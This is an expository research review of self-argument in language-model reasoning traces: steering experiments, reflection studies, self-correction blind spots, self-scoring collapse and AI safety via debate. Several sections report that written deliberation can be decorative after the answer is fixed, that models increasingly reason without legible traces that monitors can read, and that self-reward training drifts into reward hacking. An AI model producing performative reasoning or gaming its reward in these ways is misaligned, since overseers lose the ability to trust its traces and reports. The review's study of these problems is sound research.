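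Unlike a debate transcript, which has several real speakers, a reasoning trace comes from one policy, so there is no record of who "spoke" to check the labels against. Gemini found five perspectives in one chemistry trace, including a sceptical checker. This is good evidence that the passages differ in manner, but dialogue written by a single novelist would get the same result. The labels cannot establish that different processes inside the network produced the passages, or that the final answer depended on them.

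The comparison between models also shows only a correlation. R1 is more accurate than V3 and produces more argument, but the two differ in other ways. Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which conversational behaviour accounts for part of the accuracy advantage. The statistical model assumes that this behaviour affects accuracy and estimates by how much, but its fit cannot confirm the assumption.

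### Changing the model and its training

Kim and colleagues therefore intervened directly. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of features that each tend to respond to a recognisable kind of text. In an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, they picked a feature that responds to words such as "Oh!" when they mark surprise or realisation. About two thirds of the passages that activate it are conversational.

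They then added this feature to the model's activity at every token while it solved 1,024 Countdown problems. In Countdown, the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Adding the feature raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 percent and made all four conversational behaviours more frequent. Subtracting it lowered accuracy to 23.8 percent. Randomly chosen conversational features also improved accuracy by about 4 points more than randomly chosen other features.

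The researchers set the feature themselves, so they can say that it caused the gain, but not that the argument did, because the change affected both the text and the rest of the computation. Strengthening the feature also led the model to check its results against the target nearly six more times per trace, and in Countdown, trying more combinations finds more solutions with or without any disagreement. Kim and colleagues estimate that checking and three related strategies accounted for only about a fifth of the effect, which leaves most of it unexplained. The result of suppressing the feature is less favourable to their view. Suppression reduced all four behaviours but lowered the score by only 3.3 points, so the model's usual amount of internal conversation does not seem to have contributed much on this task.

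In a second intervention, Kim and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small base model, on Countdown for 250 steps, with 90 percent of the reward for a correct answer and 10 percent for the right format. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 percent. Question-and-answer passages increased first, followed by shifts of perspective and conflicts, although none of these was rewarded. By step 120 the model was writing "we" and alternating between two styles of problem-solving. This is the best support for the claim that internal argument can appear without being trained. However, reconciliation hardly increased, so the model seems to have learned to switch from one approach to another more than to weigh them against each other.

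Before reinforcement learning in the third experiment, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the model on correct solutions to the same problems. Some copies were trained on solutions written as a conversation between characters, and others on solutions written in a single voice.

| Model and training step | Dialogue first | Monologue first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, step 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | 11% | 5% |
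| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | 40% | 18% |

The form of the training text made a real difference here, and a head start in Countdown dialogues also sped up later training on a different task, telling true political headlines from fabricated ones. For Qwen, the advantage was mainly one of speed, because a copy with no such preparation eventually caught up. It is less clear which property of the dialogues helped. Conversations between characters may contain more alternatives and more checking than a monologue on the same problem, and a monologue rewritten to include both might do as well. Shu and colleagues, who trained a much stronger model to reason in dialogue, found it slightly less accurate on single questions. Conversational form may mostly help a weak model discover that it can try again. (Paying a model for the form itself creates separate problems.)

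### Changes of course and accuracy

If internal argument corrects mistakes, traces in which the model changes course should end on the right answer more often than other traces. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) found that they usually do not. They trained small Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour, rewarding correct answers, and collected over a million traces from successive stages of training. GPT-4o marked each trace in which the model switched strategies.

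Such shifts occurred in 6.31 percent of traces and did not become more common as training went on. This need not contradict the Countdown run, because the two teams counted different things. Kim and colleagues counted every self-posed question and every contradiction, while d'Aliberti and Ribeiro required an explicit cue and a real change of plan. A model could easily learn to question itself more without changing its strategy more often.

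For the smallest model, traces with a shift were right 2.57 percent of the time and traces without one 16.44 percent. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because more than four fifths of the shifts came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift. On mathematics alone, the figures were 14.4 and 32.7 percent, and the gap shrank to about 8 points after d'Aliberti and Ribeiro adjusted for the particular problem and the randomness of sampling. On crosswords, traces with a shift were more often right, but after the same adjustments that difference could have been chance.

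d'Aliberti and Ribeiro describe these shifts as generally harmful. Their data do not quite establish this. Even on a single problem, a model is more likely to change course in an attempt that is already going badly, just as patients who see a doctor are sicker on average than people who do not. The figures do rule out the idea that a mid-trace "wait" is a sign of a correct answer.

They also intervened by querying the smallest model again after its first answer, with an added sentence telling it to reconsider. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 32.2 to 40.6 percent. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong. On crosswords, accuracy rose by less than half a point. The added sentence names no error, much like the empty objection that Abbasloo and Cheng used as a control, so the benefit must come from what the model does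 with another attempt. The result is weak evidence about reflection that arises spontaneously inside one trace, because the second attempt is a separate output. It may not extend to better models either, since a second look did almost nothing for Qwen3-8B in Abbasloo and Cheng's tests.

### How often reflection overturns the first answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, took a more direct approach. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five mathematics benchmarks. They used a language model to find every point where a trace reached a candidate answer, and human readers judged 94 percent of a sample of its findings correct. They counted everything after the first candidate answer as reflection.

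Over 90 percent of reflections ended on the answer the model already had, and usually less than 2 percent corrected a wrong answer. Reflection used between 16.8 and 47.8 percent of the tokens, depending on the model, but final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first answers. This gain is small but not negligible, since 3 points would remove about one error in eight for a model whose first answers are right 77 percent of the time.

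When Kang and colleagues cut reflection short by stopping traces soon after plausible answers had appeared, they used 24.5 percent fewer tokens, and accuracy fell by at most 2.9 percent. So the reflection they cut affected the answer to only a few questions.

They then asked why training on reflective traces helps. They took correct traces that reached the right answer more than six times, cut copies at the first through sixth candidate answers, and fine-tuned two models on each set, keeping the total number of tokens equal. Accuracy was 4.05 points higher after training on traces cut at the sixth candidate than on traces cut at the first. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and better correction afterwards for only 0.3. Abbasloo and Cheng found the opposite pattern in linked contexts, where most of Qwen3-8B's gain came from its handling of the challenge. The difference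 makes sense because Abbasloo and Cheng rewarded the response to an objection, while the fine-tuning traces contained almost no corrections of mistakes after the first answer.

Kang and colleagues' definition of reflection excludes any argument before the first candidate answer. A model that considers one method, objects to it, and switches to another before calculating anything would count as showing no reflection. This may explain why they found more reflection on easier problems while Kim and colleagues, who counted behaviour across the whole trace, found more conversation on harder ones. On an easy problem, a model reaches an answer early and spends the rest of the trace rechecking it, while on a hard problem the disputes may come before any answer. Kang and colleagues' study is therefore strong evidence against late reflection as a source of accuracy, but weak evidence about earlier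 argument.

### When the model has already decided

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looked for the point at which a model settles on its answer, regardless of what it has written. The study measured the same reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 and the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS in three ways. A probe, a small classifier trained on the network's internal activity, predicted the final answer from each partial trace. In forced answering, the researchers cut the trace off and made the model answer immediately. Another language model read the partial text and reported which answer, if any, the model had reached.

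On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test that mostly requires recall, the probe and forced answering identified the final answer well before a reader of the text could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured this gap by comparing how fast the probe and the reader gained accuracy, with zero meaning they kept pace. R1 scored 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. GPT-OSS scored 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged somewhat behind its internal state even on hard questions.

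On a recall question about the term "New World Order", the probe was over 90 percent confident in an answer before R1 had written anything. Its confidence did not change as R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python 3, the probe predicted an answer that was right only for Python 2 until the thirty-eighth step, when R1 noted the difference between versions and both the text and the probe's prediction changed. A reader with only the text would have had trouble telling which deliberation was real.

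Reversals such as "wait" were somewhat informative. They appeared 0.020 times per step in traces where the probe was confident from start to finish, compared with 0.045 in other traces. Boppana and colleagues conclude that reversals reflect genuine uncertainty, and their abstract says they occur "almost exclusively" where beliefs shift. The rates support a weaker claim, since reversals were still nearly half as frequent in confident traces as in the others.

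The timing was also inconsistent. In R1 on recall questions, reconsiderations tended to follow a change in the probe's prediction, which would fit the written objection reflecting a change that had already happened. In GPT-OSS they tended to come before the change, which would fit the objection causing it. The pattern depended heavily on how many steps were allowed between the two events, so neither explanation is firmly established.

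These findings fit a compromise between Kim and colleagues and their critics. Much of the written deliberation does not affect the answer when a model can answer from memory. The trace does contribute to the answer when the model cannot answer immediately, but nobody has shown that its argumentative passages contribute more than its plain working.

### Swapping the objection

Cutting a trace short removes everything that follows, including ordinary calculation. A more specific test would change only the objection. Suppose a model calculates 18 − 6 ÷ 3 as 4, then objects that division comes first, which gives 16. An experimenter could stop the trace after this objection and replace it with an unsound one of similar length and confidence, such as a claim that the model should divide 18 by 3 and then subtract 6, which gives 0. The model would then continue from each version, perhaps a hundred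 times.

| Usual answer after the sound objection | Usual answer after the unsound objection | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | The model ignores objections, and the argument is decorative |
| 16 | 0 | The objection decides the answer, but the model follows it uncritically |
| 16 | 4 | The objection decides the answer, and the model can tell a good one from a bad one |
| 16 | 16 | The model works out the answer again for itself, whatever the objection |

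Two more versions would help to interpret the last row. One would delete the objection, and the other would replace it with a simple expression of doubt. If the model reaches 16 after the expression of doubt but not after the deletion, it needed a prompt to recheck its answer but did not need the argument. The experiment should also include trials that start from right answers, because otherwise a model that always gives in to objections could appear to be distinguishing good ones from bad.

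The choice of questions matters as much as the design. Any current model can correctly answer 16 to this sum and would probably recover from whatever text an experimenter inserted. The test needs questions on which the model is still undecided just before the objection, as measured by forcing it to answer at that point. The unsound objections should come from the model's own failed attempts, because it might reject a passage in an unfamiliar style for its style rather than its logic.

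Self-Disagreement provides a rough version of this experiment in linked contexts. The trained Qwen3-8B gave way to correct objections far more often than to wrong ones, so its final answers depended on the exchange, although the correct and wrong objections concerned different questions. None of the experiments described here provides an equivalent comparison for argument that arises spontaneously in one continuous trace.

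Checking only final answers would still miss cases where a model corrects its reasoning but then gives the wrong answer. For example, it may notice that division comes first, work out 16, and then give 4 anyway. *AhaPro* (2026), a framework for evaluating apparent moments of insight, separately measures whether the reasoning improved, whether the model kept the improvement, and whether the final answer was right. If a model answers 4 after a sound objection, the first two measurements would show whether it never took up the objection or accepted it and later dropped it.

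### Reasoning that is never written

Models can solve a growing proportion of problems without written working. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, track this in the models they test before release. Their *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) reports that many of the properties that let an observer follow a model's behaviour are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps, while the limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

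Another group found a similar figure on a wider range of tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a range for the length of task that Astra completes half the time without a trace. The range is 8 minutes to an hour, and the true figure is probably between 15 and 40 minutes. It is wide because Astra solved nearly everything in the test. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

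Part of the cause is better pretraining. In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without a trace when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts ordinary text more accurately. Some architecture changes have the same effect. They also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling what their traces contain. Both trends weaken the assumption that a trace is a full record of the reasoning.

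One such change of architecture, recurrent depth, drew public attention in September 2026. An ordinary network passes each token through its layers once, whereas recurrent depth runs some of the layers repeatedly before the next token appears, so the model can do more work between written words. A TechCrunch report, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), said Astra's use of the technique appeared limited. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research feared that developers would extend it until a model reasoned almost entirely without words. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reported OpenAI researchers' reply that they had restricted the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, expected traces to become harder to monitor anyway, for reasons unrelated to architecture.

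This means that readers of an internal argument need to pay more attention to how difficult the question was for the model. R1's written deliberation mostly had no effect on its answers to questions it could answer from memory. A model that can do 40 minutes of a student's work without writing may treat many mathematics problems the same way. The AIME, the hardest benchmark Kang and colleagues used, allows contestants an average of 12 minutes per problem. Such a model might write out a solver, a critic and a ruling after it has already settled on an answer. Boppana and colleagues saw a hint of this trend in one family of models, where the largest settled on its answers earliest. A trace without objections also does not show that the model considered none. Most of the evidence on reflection comes from models much weaker than Astra, so it probably overstates how much written argument matters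 in the newest ones.

Training may be able to strengthen the connection between the argument and the answer. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a reward for traces that make the model's own output easier to predict, which requires no labels or monitoring model. On models whose traces had not been deliberately degraded, the training made the trace more relevant to the final answer and helped observers predict unsafe responses. But a trace written to justify a settled answer also predicts that answer very well. Swapping the objection would show whether this training makes the argument part of the decision or only a better account of it.

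## The case that shared weights share errors

An objection that changes the answer is useful only if the answer was wrong, and sceptics doubt that a model can catch its own mistakes. If the solver got an answer wrong because of a gap in its knowledge, the critic has the same gap because it uses the same weights. This limits the critic even when the reward is based on an answer key. If the reward is based on the model's own verdict, training may also make the model more lenient instead of more accurate.

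### Two critics with the same accuracy

Suppose a solver answers 100 questions and gets 30 wrong. A critic then judges every answer and makes 30 mistakes, either accepting a wrong answer or objecting to a right one. Whenever it objects to a wrong answer, it supplies the right one.

If the critic's mistakes are independent of the solver's, it misjudges 30 percent of the wrong answers and 30 percent of the right ones, so it catches 21 of the solver's 30 errors. If the mistakes are strongly correlated, 24 of the critic's 30 mistakes might fall on questions that the solver also got wrong, and the critic then catches only 6 of the solver's errors. The correlation in that case is 0.71, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical.

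| Out of 100 questions | Independent mistakes | Correlated mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Solver's errors that the critic catches | 21 | 6 |
| Solver's errors that the critic misses | 9 | 24 |
| Right answers that the critic disputes | 21 | 6 |
| Right in the end, if the model accepts every objection | 70 | 70 |
| Right in the end, if the model rules perfectly | 91 | 76 |

Both critics are right 70 percent of the time. A model that accepted every objection would gain nothing from either critic, because it would spoil as many right answers as it fixed wrong ones. Ruling perfectly on every objection would add 21 right answers with the independent critic but only 6 with the correlated one. The correlated critic never points out the other 24 errors, so better rulings cannot correct them. Ordering the critic to object every time does not help either, because a critic that shares the solver's misconception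 will object to something else.

How strongly the solver's and critic's errors correlate depends on the questions. In Abbasloo and Cheng's training exchanges, the critic was right almost as often when the first answer was wrong as when it was right, which suggests that their errors were nearly independent. But Abbasloo and Cheng had discarded the questions that the model almost never solved, and on those the solver and critic would usually fail together.

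### Early attempts at self-correction

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on a sample of grade-school mathematics problems fell from 95.5 to 91.5 percent after one review and to 89.0 percent after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8 to 38.1 percent on a test of common sense. Some earlier studies reported gains, but they used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right. When the answer key was used this way, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.9 to 84.3 percent on the mathematics problems.

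On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it fixed wrong ones. Missed errors alone cannot explain the drop in accuracy, because a critic that missed every error would leave accuracy unchanged. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct. They also suspect that asking a model to look for problems pushes it towards a different answer whether or not there is a problem.

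Debate between copies of GPT-3.5 improved on a single answer, but so did sampling more answers and taking the most common one. With nine responses for each method, debate scored 83.0 percent and voting scored 88.2 percent.

These experiments used prompting alone. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained the second attempt and found a different failure. When they rewarded a model for a correct second answer, both attempts improved but the gap between them did not widen. The model had learned to give its best answer first and then repeat it, which they call behaviour collapse. On the training problems, this earns as much reward as learning to correct mistakes, so the reward does not favour learning correction.

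Their method, SCoRe, tries to make correction the better strategy. In its first stage, it trains the second attempt while a penalty keeps the first attempt close to the original model's, so there are still mistakes to fix. The second stage trains both attempts and adds a bonus to the reward for the second:

$$b = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is a positive multiplier. The bonus is positive when the model corrects a mistake, negative when it changes a right answer to a wrong one, and zero when both attempts are right or both are wrong. SCoRe needs reference answers only during training.

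Before SCoRe training, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6 percent of 500 mathematics problems on its first attempt and 41.4 percent on its second. After training, it solved 60.0 percent on the first attempt and 64.4 percent on the second. That gain of 4.4 points shrank to 2.2 without the first training stage and to 2.6 without the reward bonus.

Most of this improvement came from leaving right answers alone. Before training, the model lost 11.2 points between its first and second attempts, and after training it gained 4.4. Of that 15.6-point difference, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and 1.2 from correcting more wrong ones. The trained model still failed to fix about six in seven of its wrong first answers. On programming problems, a different Gemini model fixed nearly a third of its wrong first attempts after the same kind of training, so the limit varies by task.

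### Leniency towards its own text

A model may fail to correct a mistake because it lacks the knowledge, or because it does not use knowledge it has. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by putting the same error in two places. In one version the error was in the user's message, and in the other it was in the model's own unfinished reply. The measure is

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}$$

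If a model recovers from 80 percent of the errors in a user's message but only 20 percent of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot is 75 percent, the relative drop between the two rates. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5 percent. The tests included mistakes as simple as an answer off by one.

This form of leniency was easy to reduce. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3 percent without any training. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 reasoning traces, most of them outside mathematics, cut it by 76 percent. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot to begin with. Tsui traces the problem to training data. The typical example in ordinary instruction datasets contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on", while typical examples in two datasets written by reasoning models contain 30 and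 170 of them.

Tsui also found a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes text in the user's position from text in the model's. Shifting this activity towards the user's side made two small models correct more of their own errors. It is still unsettled why models miss their own errors. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that methods for improving self-correction do not formally explain why writing a token makes a model less able to detect an error in it.

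All these figures come from errors that Tsui planted. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. Changing the apparent author therefore helped a great deal with planted errors but little with natural ones. This is good evidence that a fresh context cannot remove shared blind spots, although some of the questions may have been too hard for the models. Giving the same errors to a different model of similar ability would show how much of the problem comes from sharing weights.

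In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied ratings instead of corrections. In their main test, a model wrote a patch for a software problem and rated how likely the patch was to be correct. The model gave the rating in the same reply, in a follow-up turn, or in a fresh context where the patch appeared in the user's message. They measured how often a patch that passed its tests received a higher rating than one that failed.

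| Where the model rates its own patch | Chance that a working patch outranks a faulty one |
|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 |
| Follow-up turn | 0.92 |
| Same reply | 0.89 |

When the model rated its patch in the same reply, its ratings of faulty patches rose more than its ratings of working ones. The share of pairs in which it rated the faulty patch higher therefore rose from about 1 in 100 to 11 in 100. In one test on insecure code, the model was five times as likely to approve a patch when its position marked it as the model's own. The patch's position mattered more than a statement that the model had written it. Adding that statement in a fresh context moved average ratings by no more than about half a point out of ten.

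This result favours linked contexts over one continuous trace. It also shows a weakness in how developers test such critics. A test on a fixed set of examples would not have revealed the problem, because when a model rated patches that another model had written, its ranking score was 0.99 in every layout.

A larger reasoning budget did not consistently reduce the bias in Claude Sonnet 4, whereas the reasoning models in Tsui's study had almost no blind spot. This may be because Tsui's models could repair a solution they were still writing, while Khullar and colleagues asked for a verdict on finished work. Training on long traces may teach a model to correct its work in progress without teaching it to judge that work once finished.

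The 0.99 in a fresh context also counts against the strongest version of the sceptical view. The model that wrote a faulty patch could nearly always rank it below a working one when it was presented as someone else's text. Tsui's task was harder because the model had to reach the right answer, not just give a lower rating. A critic with shared weights may therefore be much better at noticing that something is doubtful than at identifying what is wrong.

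### Two ways to raise a self-assigned score

So far the model's leniency has affected only its judgement. If its verdicts also set the reward, the leniency can feed back into training. Let the measured reward be the average score that a model gives its own outputs:

$$M(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, s_\theta(x, y)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of output $y$ for prompt $x$, and $s_\theta(x,y)$ is the score. The weights appear twice, so there are two ways for a change in them to raise the reward:

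$$\nabla M = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[s_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]}_{\text{better-scoring outputs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla s_\theta(x,y)\big]}_{\text{higher scores for the same outputs}}$$

An ordinary policy-gradient update uses only the first term. It treats each score as a fixed number and makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If the scorer is separate and frozen, the second term is zero.

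The second term enters directly if joint training also updates the scorer to increase the same reward. It can also enter as a side effect, because an update meant for the solver also changes the scorer's weights. This side effect does not necessarily make the scorer more lenient, and an equal rise in every score gives no output an advantage over the others. But nothing in the update prevents a drift toward leniency, which would raise the measured reward and look like progress.

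In the 100-question example, correlated mistakes make this worse. If each approval scores 1 and each objection 0, the independent critic approves 58 answers and the correlated one 88, although only 70 are right. If the solver improves from 70 right answers to 85 and each critic still approves right and wrong answers at the same rates, the measured reward rises from 0.58 to 0.64 with the independent critic, but only from 0.88 to about 0.90 with the correlated one. Approving everything would raise it to 1 without improving any answers. The more a scorer shares the solver's mistakes, the less better answers raise the reward compared with more lenient scoring.

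### Always-yes collapse and its remedies

In the extreme case, which Dash and colleagues call always-yes collapse, the model approves nearly every response on every requirement. This caused the fall from 73.9 to 55.1 percent on IFEval over 400 steps. That run trained the generator and the scorer together, so it cannot separate the effect of joint training from the side effects of shared weights.

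The scorer probably did not drift towards approval because it was lenient towards text in its own turn, since it received each response in a fresh prompt, labelled as the work of "an AI Assistant". A fresh prompt therefore does not protect against this drift when a model's verdicts set its own reward.

Training cannot make a frozen copy of the starting model more lenient as a scorer. With that copy as the scorer, accuracy after 200 steps was 73.83 percent, almost unchanged from the start. With two outside models as scorers and the same checklists, it reached 82.41 and 84.00 percent. Freezing the scorer prevented the collapse, but the copy's judgement was too poor to improve the model's accuracy. This may be because the copy shared the model's mistakes, although the outside scorers were also better at the task. Testing an equally weak scorer from another model family would help separate the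 two explanations.

Dash and colleagues then tried to stabilise joint training with three additions:

- Labelled examples train the scorer on responses whose correct verdicts are already known. These give it a standard that does not depend on its own opinion.
- Replay trains the scorer on the solver's recent responses, using the scorer's own confident verdicts as labels. With eight votes on a requirement, six or more approvals make a positive example and three or fewer a negative one.
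- A penalty lowers the approval rate on requirements that received at least one approving vote, if the response as a whole failed the checklist.

They tested these in separate runs of 100 steps, each starting from the original model.

| Training | IFEval accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.89% |
| Labelled examples, three votes, penalty weight 0.5 | 74.77% |
| Labelled examples, three votes, penalty weight 0.1 | 75.56% |
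| Labelled examples and replay, three votes | 76.27% |
| Labelled examples and replay, eight votes | 77.02% |

Even with the remedies, the best version of self-scoring gained only 3.1 points in 100 steps, much less than the 8.5 and 10.1 points gained with outside scorers in 200 steps. The heavier penalty probably did worse because some of the approvals it punishes are right. For example, a reply can fail the checklist for being too long and still deserve approval for being in French.

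None of these runs started from a collapsed model, so they do not show that the remedies can restore lost performance. The design gives reasons to doubt that replay and the penalty could. Once a scorer approves everything, no response fails the checklist, so the penalty never applies. Replay would then label every response as correct and reinforce the collapse. Only the labelled examples would still counteract it. The runs were also a quarter as long as the one that reached 55.1 percent, so it is unclear whether the remedies prevent a collapse or only delay it.

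Extra votes average out random variation between verdicts, but not a misconception that every vote shares. For $n$ votes whose errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average error is $\rho + (1-\rho)/n$ times that of a single vote. Eight votes cut the variance by 87.5 percent if their errors are independent, but by only 26 percent if the correlation is 0.7.

The labelled examples are the only remedy that brings in information from outside the model. They make training safer, but they also weaken the original appeal of self-scoring, which was that it needed no outside judgements.

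### Rewards for agreement

Another way to train without an answer key is to reward a model for agreeing with its own most common answer. Taking a majority vote of three samples raises accuracy on a question from 60 percent to 64.8 percent, but lowers it from 40 percent to 35.2 percent if the model's wrong answers are all the same. Rewarding the majority therefore strengthens whichever answer the model already gives most often.

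*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2025) uses debate to improve the majority answer that serves as a training label. In its method, Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment, three copies of a model answer a question in separate contexts, read each other's reasoning and answer again. Training then makes responses that reached the final majority answer more likely and dissenting ones less likely. The copies are peers rather than a solver and a critic, but the reward still comes from the model's own answers.

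With its most effective training variant, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved on competition mathematics from 22.9 to 46.0 percent when it answered alone, and from 32.8 to 59.7 percent after debate. A 4-billion-parameter Phi model gained much less when it answered alone, from 34.6 to 37.4 percent. Majority labels worked about as well as reference answers. Under one form of reinforcement learning, the Llama model's accuracy after debate on competition mathematics was 44.8 percent with majority labels and 48.6 percent with reference answers. On grade-school problems, it was 84.2 percent with majority labels and 83.2 percent with reference answers.

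Some of the improvement came from models finishing their answers more often. The experiments limited responses to 256 tokens, and untrained models often failed to give an answer that the grading program could read. A 2-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 0.5 to 16.8 percent on GPQA, a four-option science test. Both scores are below the 25 percent expected from guessing, so the gain is hardly evidence of better scientific reasoning. Samanta and colleagues report that improvements persisted without the token limit, so formatting does not account for all of them. They also acknowledge that the method needs a reasonably capable model and could amplify that model's existing biases.

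Training on votes taken without debate was less reliable. When reinforcement learning rewarded agreement with the first-round vote, accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell by 22.3 points for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and by 13.5 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Training on pairs of majority and minority responses from the same round raised accuracy by 1.6 and 12.9 points. Pairs from the debate raised it by 3.7 and 18.2 points, so the training method mattered more than the debate on this test.

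Agreement can also spread from one question to another. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that training a model on its own majority votes was stable with up to 128 problems but led to reward hacking with 512 or more. Ding (2026) set out to explain this finding in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*. In the extreme form of this reward hacking, a model gives the same answer to every problem.

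Ding's simplified model has $N$ questions, each with two possible answers, plus and minus. A number $z_i$ sets the preference on question $i$, and the probability of answering plus is $p_i = 1/(1+e^{-z_i})$. Part of $z_i$ belongs to that question alone, and part comes from a parameter that all questions share, with strength $\lambda$. When the reward comes from a majority vote of three, the average push on a question is

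$$F(z) = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

This is positive when plus is already the likelier answer and negative when minus is. With learning rate $\eta$, the preference then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

where $\langle F\rangle$ is the average push across all questions. The first term moves each question towards its own majority answer. It shrinks as $N$ grows, because each question gets a smaller share of the training. The second term moves every question in the same direction, at a rate that does not depend on $N$.

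If half the questions lean each way, the average push starts at zero. Random sampling soon creates a small imbalance, which grows for as long as the questions are undecided, with $p$ between about 0.21 and 0.79. Adding questions keeps each one undecided for longer and gives the imbalance more time to take over. The collapse begins above a critical number of questions:

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 G}$$

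Here $\delta$ is the size of the initial imbalance, and $G$ is larger when the model starts out less confident. Doubling the shared strength cuts the critical number to roughly a quarter. In simulations with $\lambda = 0.1$, the critical number was about 536. In runs that collapsed, the measured reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80 to 50 percent, no better than guessing.

Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to pick which of two sets of three digits had the larger sum. The network collapsed more often when trained on more problems. A version built without the shared direction didn't collapse until Ding put that direction back. This is stronger evidence for the mechanism than the simulations, because Ding changed the suspected cause directly.

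A bonus for answering plus and minus equally often stopped the network from giving the same answer every time, but its accuracy still fell to chance. The network had learned another rule that kept its answers balanced but was unrelated to the sums. A monitor that checked only for repeated answers would have missed this failure.

The theory was less successful at predicting which runs would collapse. With a 50 percent cutoff, its best forecasts from the untrained network were right in 71 percent of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. Ding did not test pretrained language models, so developers cannot yet use the formula to determine how many problems are safe.

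Samanta and colleagues trained on 1,500 questions from each dataset, well above 512, and still saw large gains. One likely reason is that their method fixes the majority labels before each round of training, so an imbalance that develops during the round cannot change them. In Ding's model, by contrast, every update also shifts the next vote.

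## The case for opposed rewards and an outside judge

A model that grades its own answers can get more reward by approving all of them, which is how always-yes collapse begins. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game that removes this incentive. Two copies of a model argue in front of a judge, and each gains only what the other loses. The paper's goal was to let people supervise AI systems whose answers they could not check unaided.

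### The 2018 proposal

Both copies see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements until the judge picks a winner. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one copy proposes Alaska while the other proposes Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to weigh every fact about both places, because either copy would have used a better reply if it had one. One line of argument can therefore stand in for all the others. After training, the model can answer questions without holding a debate.

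The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend every part of a false story, while an honest opponent needs to find only one part that fails. If the claim is true, both copies do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as one that experiments have to settle for each kind of question.

They suggest using the same weights for both copies, because a much stronger copy could tell lies that its opponent couldn't refute. They also suggest letting each copy read the other's internal activity from earlier turns, which would come close to a single model arguing with itself. A copy could then easily detect its opponent's intentional lies, but would still have to convince the judge.

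Opposed rewards make agreement worthless even when the weights are shared. Let $V(a,b)$ be the solver's expected reward when weights $a$ play the solver and weights $b$ play the critic. The critic's expected reward is then $1 - V(a,b)$. With one set of weights $\theta$ in both roles, the two rewards always add up to 1, so no change to $\theta$ can raise the total. The model can still learn, because training improves each role while treating the other role's text as fixed:

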